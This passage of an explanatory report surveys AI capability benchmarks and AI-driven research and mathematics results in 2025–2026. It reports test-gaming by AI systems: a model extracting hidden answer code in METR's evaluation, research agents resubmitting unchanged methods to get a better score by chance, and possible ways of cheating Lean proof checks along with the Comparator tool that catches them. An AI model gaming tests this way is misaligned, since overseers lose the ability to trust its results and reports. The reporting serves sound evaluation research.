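Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, keep the denominator of the fraction small. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell correct. In one public puzzle, the first grid contains green lines on a black background, some of which form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the area inside each loop is yellow. Solving it requires only an idea of inside and outside. Chollet limited the puzzles to such "core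 knowledge", which also covers objects, counting and simple geometry, so that people and machines would start on similar terms.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with more interacting parts. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

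### Scores from 2019 to December 2026

Individual people fail many of these puzzles. Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) found that people averaged 64 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's test-takers averaged about 60 per cent, though each puzzle was solved by at least two people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a human score of 100 per cent, meaning that people collectively solved every game, not that each person did.

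According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI approaches scored below 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. The following table shows later results from that paper, the ARC Prize leaderboard and Faisal's report of its December results in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 rows all use the same standard test software.

| Test | Date | System | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
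| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | MindsAI, leading competition entry | 55.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
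| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 |

Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they score lower than the large commercial models. On ARC-AGI-2, this lag lasted less than a year. The researcher Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25 per cent. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winners' press release, reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the main prize.

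ARC-AGI-3 scores mean something different from the others, because they also depend on efficiency. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

and it can't exceed 1. A system that needs ten times as many moves as the human baseline gets 1 per cent for the level, and one that needs twice as many gets 25 per cent. This penalises trial and error in the game, although thinking between moves is free. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players.

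The rapid gains may partly reflect training on this type of game. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Keeping the ARC-AGI-3 games secret still prevents models from memorising solutions, but not from training on similar games.

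*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a broader objection, that a system can solve ARC-AGI-1's puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of predefined operations. Most real problems don't come with a list of operations or a quick way to test answers. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, very small by current standards, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. So a narrow system can make some progress on these tests. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to solve by brute force because every experiment in the game uses up a move.

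### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

To play a game, a model needs a *harness*, software that sends it the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers between moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its models, which keep the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories instead of losing them. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

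OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3 per cent with the same two memory features enabled. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's view that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness made for the benchmark is not. An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 supports his objection to such harnesses. With a harness that people had written for one known game, the model scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

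Which harness is better depends on the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7. For a comparison with people, the adapter is arguably fairer, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. By November, the choice of harness affected which model ranked first. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2 to 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness, but with the adapters GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent and Fable 5.2 reached 97.7.

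With its adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it now considers that expectation wrong.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC-AGI-3 samples a small part of that range. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

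### FrontierMath Tier 4

ARC-AGI uses problems that are easy for people, while FrontierMath, by Epoch AI, uses unpublished mathematics problems that are hard even for specialists. Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest problems, Tier 4, are research-level and can take experts weeks.

When Epoch launched Tier 4 with 50 problems in July 2025, the best system scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. It later solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

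The two percentages come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so older scores may understate what models could do. But the change in problems cannot explain a rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent.

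Contamination is harder to rule out. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch holds some back for independent testing. A model can also benefit from closely related published work without having seen the problem itself. But nobody can solve these problems just by looking up a standard method, so the result is better evidence of reasoning than a high score on school mathematics.

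### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Asking a modern model to pretend it's 1914 doesn't remove what it knows. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that such prompts didn't produce convincing period text, and some models added disclaimers that they were unfamiliar with something "as of 1914". Researchers therefore train new models on old text, and these could also be used to run Hassabis's test of whether a machine could discover general relativity.

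The largest such model so far is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on text from before 1931 and then tested it on problems in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. For each problem, the model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts. It solved some of the problems, so it must have learned part of the language from the examples alone.

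The independent researcher Michael Hla ran a more ambitious test with a smaller model, described in *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* The model had 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text. 张 (2026) reports the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's light quanta, but it might have been adapting Newton's idea that light consists of particles. Most of its answers sounded plausible but explained nothing. It also failed on general relativity, even though Hla had given it the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein develop the theory.

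These failures are weak evidence about LLMs in general. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 60 times as many as talkie's 260 billion and 700 times as many as Hla's model had. Old text is also scarce and badly transcribed. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power.

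A success might reflect leaked knowledge instead of reasoning, because later information gets into the training data through new prefaces, footnotes and wrong library dates. Despite a filter, Talkie's training left it with information about the Second World War and the United Nations, and 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

Developers often check a cutoff by measuring a model's surprise, or how improbable it rates descriptions of events from each year. Talkie's surprise rises after its 1930 cutoff, as expected. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, found a similar rise in models without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection containing the test text, so the rise alone doesn't prove that a cutoff held. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) also describes asking direct questions about 2,344 events between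 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff can reveal that later text leaked into the training data.

Another experiment avoids leaks by training on simulated data. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on many planetary systems that obey Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it fit the data without finding the single law behind them, and its implied law of gravity was wrong in a different way for each system.

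### Which grades of novelty the tests reach

A test can only demonstrate the kind of novelty that its problems require. The table gives the highest grade for each.

| Test | What the solver has to find | Highest grade it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Base-9 arithmetic, GSM-Symbolic, Tower of Hanoi | An answer by a known method | None |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2, talkie's Python test | A rule or program made from a few given ideas | New combination |
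| ARC-AGI-3 | The rules and goal of an unfamiliar game | New result, within a tiny invented world |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The answer to an unpublished problem | New result, though its author already knows it |
| Cutoff-date models asked for relativity or quantum theory | A theory that replaces familiar concepts | New concept |

AI systems now do very well on tests in every row but the last. No test has yet shown an AI system forming a new concept. The models that have attempted such a test failed, but they are too small for this to confirm Zahavy's claim that LLMs can't form new concepts. Larger cutoff-date models would make the test more informative, but the supply of old text limits their size.

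Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Its designers can't rely on a fixed answer key because they will have to score ideas they didn't think of themselves. But if they accept any idea that makes correct predictions, a system might pass by combining known ideas in a complicated way.

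## Controlled tests of AI systems doing research

The problems in ARC-AGI and FrontierMath have known answers, whereas researchers work on unanswered questions and must also decide what would count as an answer. AI research has four main parts: engineering (writing code and keeping the computers running), running experiments, choosing questions, and judging results. Judging includes deciding which criticisms matter and when to abandon an approach. Each kind of controlled test covers only some of these parts.

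| Kind of test | Who or what grades the work | Parts of research it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with a fixed task | A program | Engineering, running experiments |
| Search for a method that improves a fixed score | A program | The same, plus the choice of method |
| Blind review of ideas or papers | Experts who don't know the author | Choosing questions; for papers, also the finished work |
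| Work on an unpublished research question | Experts who have studied that question | Everything except the choice of the main question |
| Randomised trial with human developers | A clock | Engineering by people with AI help |

### Benchmarks that a program can score

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the findings of a published study from its code and data. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, the best agent completed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of its designers, declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95 per cent, including manual corrections to the grading. The same model had scored 42 per cent with a different harness, the software around the model, so some earlier failures probably came from the harnesses.

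RE-Bench consists of seven harder problems in machine-learning engineering. In the original 2024 tests, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Agents have since overtaken experts at several tasks scored by a fixed metric. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites examples such as finding faster ways to train a language model of GPT-2's size.

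### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit institute in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled professionals on each task and gives the agent six attempts at the same task. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- t is the time a human expert needs for the task.
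- h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.
- k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the agent succeeds four times out of five. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures imply that k is about 0.58. With that value, the curve predicts a 39% chance of success on a ten-hour task. So a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop beyond the 50% horizon.

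METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long agents take. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. They are also self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, while an employee who knows the project might need less. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did much worse when it graded their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

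### Why the 2026 measurements became unreliable

When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Within about a year, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But The Decoder points out that only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

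Cheating then made the numbers even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
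|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. The judgement covers only this model, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Astra less than three months later.

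Even below 16 hours, equal jumps in the time horizon don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

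Ramez Naam makes a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. METR and OpenAI use different tasks and graders, but the difference in their results is what one would expect if real work is messier than a benchmark.

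### Automated researchers with a fixed target

Developers can give agents a goal and let them look for a method, instead of setting them an engineering problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study connected with Anthropic. They chose ten alignment failures, which are ways a model acts against what its developers or users want, such as deceiving people or revealing private information.

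Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their findings and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

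(score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score).

It combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent. This made it hard for agents to score well by exploiting a single test.

The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. In each case, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

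Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's rate of about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for that long would cost about $128 plus the training hardware, whereas one researcher working eight hours at $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

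Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw results and so couldn't improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. But chance alone doesn't explain why the methods also worked on unseen tests and larger models.

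Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the human ideas brought no improvement. As the agents' scores rose, the variety of their proposals stayed flat or fell slightly, so the agents seem to have gained more from refining methods than from finding new kinds of method.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored close to the released model on the ten failures. This is a small, working example of recursive self-improvement, although people chose the failures and the benchmarks. Some agents also cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Monitoring caught 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, which were excluded.

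### Blind reviews of ideas and papers

When there is no fixed score, researchers can ask experts to compare AI and human work without knowing which is which. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford did this in 2024 with research proposals on language technology. Reviewers rated the LLM's proposals as more novel than those of human experts, at about 5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale, but slightly less feasible. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned proposals, each spending more than 100 hours. When other experts reviewed the finished projects blind, ratings fell much more for the LLM's ideas than for the human ones, and the LLM's lead disappeared or reversed. Expert reviewers therefore don't reliably recognize in advance which original-looking proposals will make good research.

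Papers written by AI have also gone through ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which the system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. A major language technology conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, though humans helped prepare the manuscript.

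Acceptance is weak evidence of research ability because peer review is partly random. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each poor paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

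### Agents given an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with what they call *shadow evaluations*. They take the main question of a good unpublished paper, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to review the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that LLMs adopt and the other about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra money for computing. The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

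The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for fixing one bug in the harness. They read the literature, repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon, and moved on to narrower ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few detectors without success and concluded that no detector of that kind could work, which one author called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their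 model budget unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy that saw only the finished paper. These reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the copy never recommended acceptance. But it listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. The personas paper got its highest rating for originality, 3 out of 4, and was rated 1 for clarity. The agents therefore failed less from a lack of new ideas than from poor judgement about which ideas to pursue and when the evidence was good enough.

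Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness. That agent found a better real-world dataset but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and made most of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, a possible bias that they disclose. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The study is good evidence that mid-2026 agents couldn't replace a researcher on such projects, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

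### Trials with human developers

Most AI research still involves people working with AI, so METR has also tested how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

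The trial measured early-2025 tools, and its result no longer describes current ones. METR began a successor in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that tasks took about 18 per cent less time with AI for programmers from the original group and about 4 per cent less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the ones where AI would have helped most. It decided to redesign the experiment.

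The original trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. In a survey in METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR doubts the size of that effect.

The same caution applies to METR's largest investigation so far, an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, but that estimate comes from interviews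 and informal polls and dates from late in the year that the benchmark figure covers. If both figures were right and covered the same period, Amdahl's law would imply that AI speeds up only about half of the work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He adds that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*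 (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How far the gap between execution and judgement holds

The newest tests still show a gap between models and people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

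The results so far suggest that agents do well when a program can score the outcome, even if they also have to choose a method, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. They do badly when they have to decide for themselves what a good outcome is. Developers might narrow the gap by training agents on the verdicts of AI reviewers, if those verdicts are accurate. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether theirs were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

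Training on unreliable verdicts could make matters worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research on hard-to-check tasks could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made a system safe.

How far AI can improve AI depends largely on how much of AI research needs this kind of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from improving well-defined scores. Genewein and colleagues expect full automation to have the largest effect, but think a partial loop through better training data is plausibly already running. If only people could choose questions and judge results, and this work took up a tenth of a project, then by Amdahl's law agents could make the project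 at most ten times as fast, so the gains would eventually stop compounding.

The same studies give more support to the assumption that AI can do new research than their rejections suggest. Agents combined known methods in new ways, and some of the combinations worked on tests the agents had never seen. The personas agent also found a minor result that interested the researchers. None of the studies required a new concept, so they did not test the abstraction barrier.

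## Discoveries credited to AI systems

Most discoveries credited to AI systems come from fields where a program can score the outcome, which is also true of the controlled tests where agents do best. The clearest cases are in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof or a construction that no human has seen before. But companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce, and mathematicians often steer the search. To judge a discovery, one therefore needs to know what the system did, what people did, and who checked the result.

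### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early system that found new mathematics with the help of an LLM. The LLM doesn't write the answer itself. It writes a program that produces an answer, and a loop improves that program:

1. People write a scoring program that can rate any candidate answer, and a crude first program that produces one.
2. The system picks a few of the best programs so far and includes them in a prompt to the LLM.
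3. The LLM writes a new version.
4. A computer runs the new version, discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise scores its answer.
5. The system stores good programs in several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other approaches, and returns to step 2.

The LLM's mistakes do little harm because step 4 removes them. But the loop works only where people can write a fast and reliable scoring program.

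FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*. In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each feature. A cap set is a collection of cards without any such trio, and the largest has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496. FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. A computer can confirm this almost instantly by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs of cards, that the one card that would complete a trio is not in the collection.

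AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses the same kind of loop with stronger LLMs. It can rewrite programs hundreds of lines long, and it needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The reduction grows with size, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices and the method applied again at each level. A matrix with 4,096 rows has six levels, so AlphaEvolve's method uses 1 − (48/49)⁶, or about 12 per cent, fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

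Within weeks of this result, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers. A method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 takes only 46, but it fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can't be used recursively.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Google DeepMind also used it to speed up part of the software that trains Gemini, the LLM that AlphaEvolve uses, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1 per cent. This is a real but very small example of AI self-improvement. In all these cases, people chose the problem and defined what counted as better.

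### What a Lean proof guarantees

A claim about infinitely many numbers needs a proof, because scoring a candidate can't establish it. AI companies increasingly publish their proofs in Lean, where a small core program, the kernel, checks each step against basic rules of logic. The AI's failed attempts don't matter if the final proof passes.

The kernel can't check that the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean's arithmetic of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The harmless-looking statement

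(n − 1) + 1 = n for every n

is therefore false in Lean, because the left side is 1 when n is 0. A careless translation of a famous conjecture could be just as easy to disprove. Ordinary ambiguity causes trouble too. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers. An AI agent disproved the claim under one reading of the word and proved it under another, while a third reading is still open.

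An AI system might also cheat by redefining a term, adding the conclusion as an assumption or switching off the kernel's checks. Lean's developers wrote a tool called Comparator to catch this. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The kernel itself could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

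A Lean proof does not show whether a result is important or original. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by GPT-6 Astra, with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to judge whether the results mattered and that none had been peer reviewed.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still open. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the claim.

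Later solutions were new. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relies on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. Bloom considers this solution and two others a turning point because many mathematicians had worked on these problems. Many earlier AI solutions addressed forgotten problems and only slightly modified known techniques.

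Bloom then selected 68 conjectures for Epoch AI, choosing those that seemed hardest and most interesting. All were open in August 2026, and he judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

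| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Solved in | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colours needed for networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
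| 548 | Links that force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given smaller one | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of its two solutions. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost nearly $70,000 each. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

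Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. The task is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection of them has a different sum. Powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best known construction had reached about 22 per cent. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes for large n. Its proof used matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found that more natural.

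By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had written them, and many came with Lean proofs. The collection included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is a Millennium Prize Problem, and a result on where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

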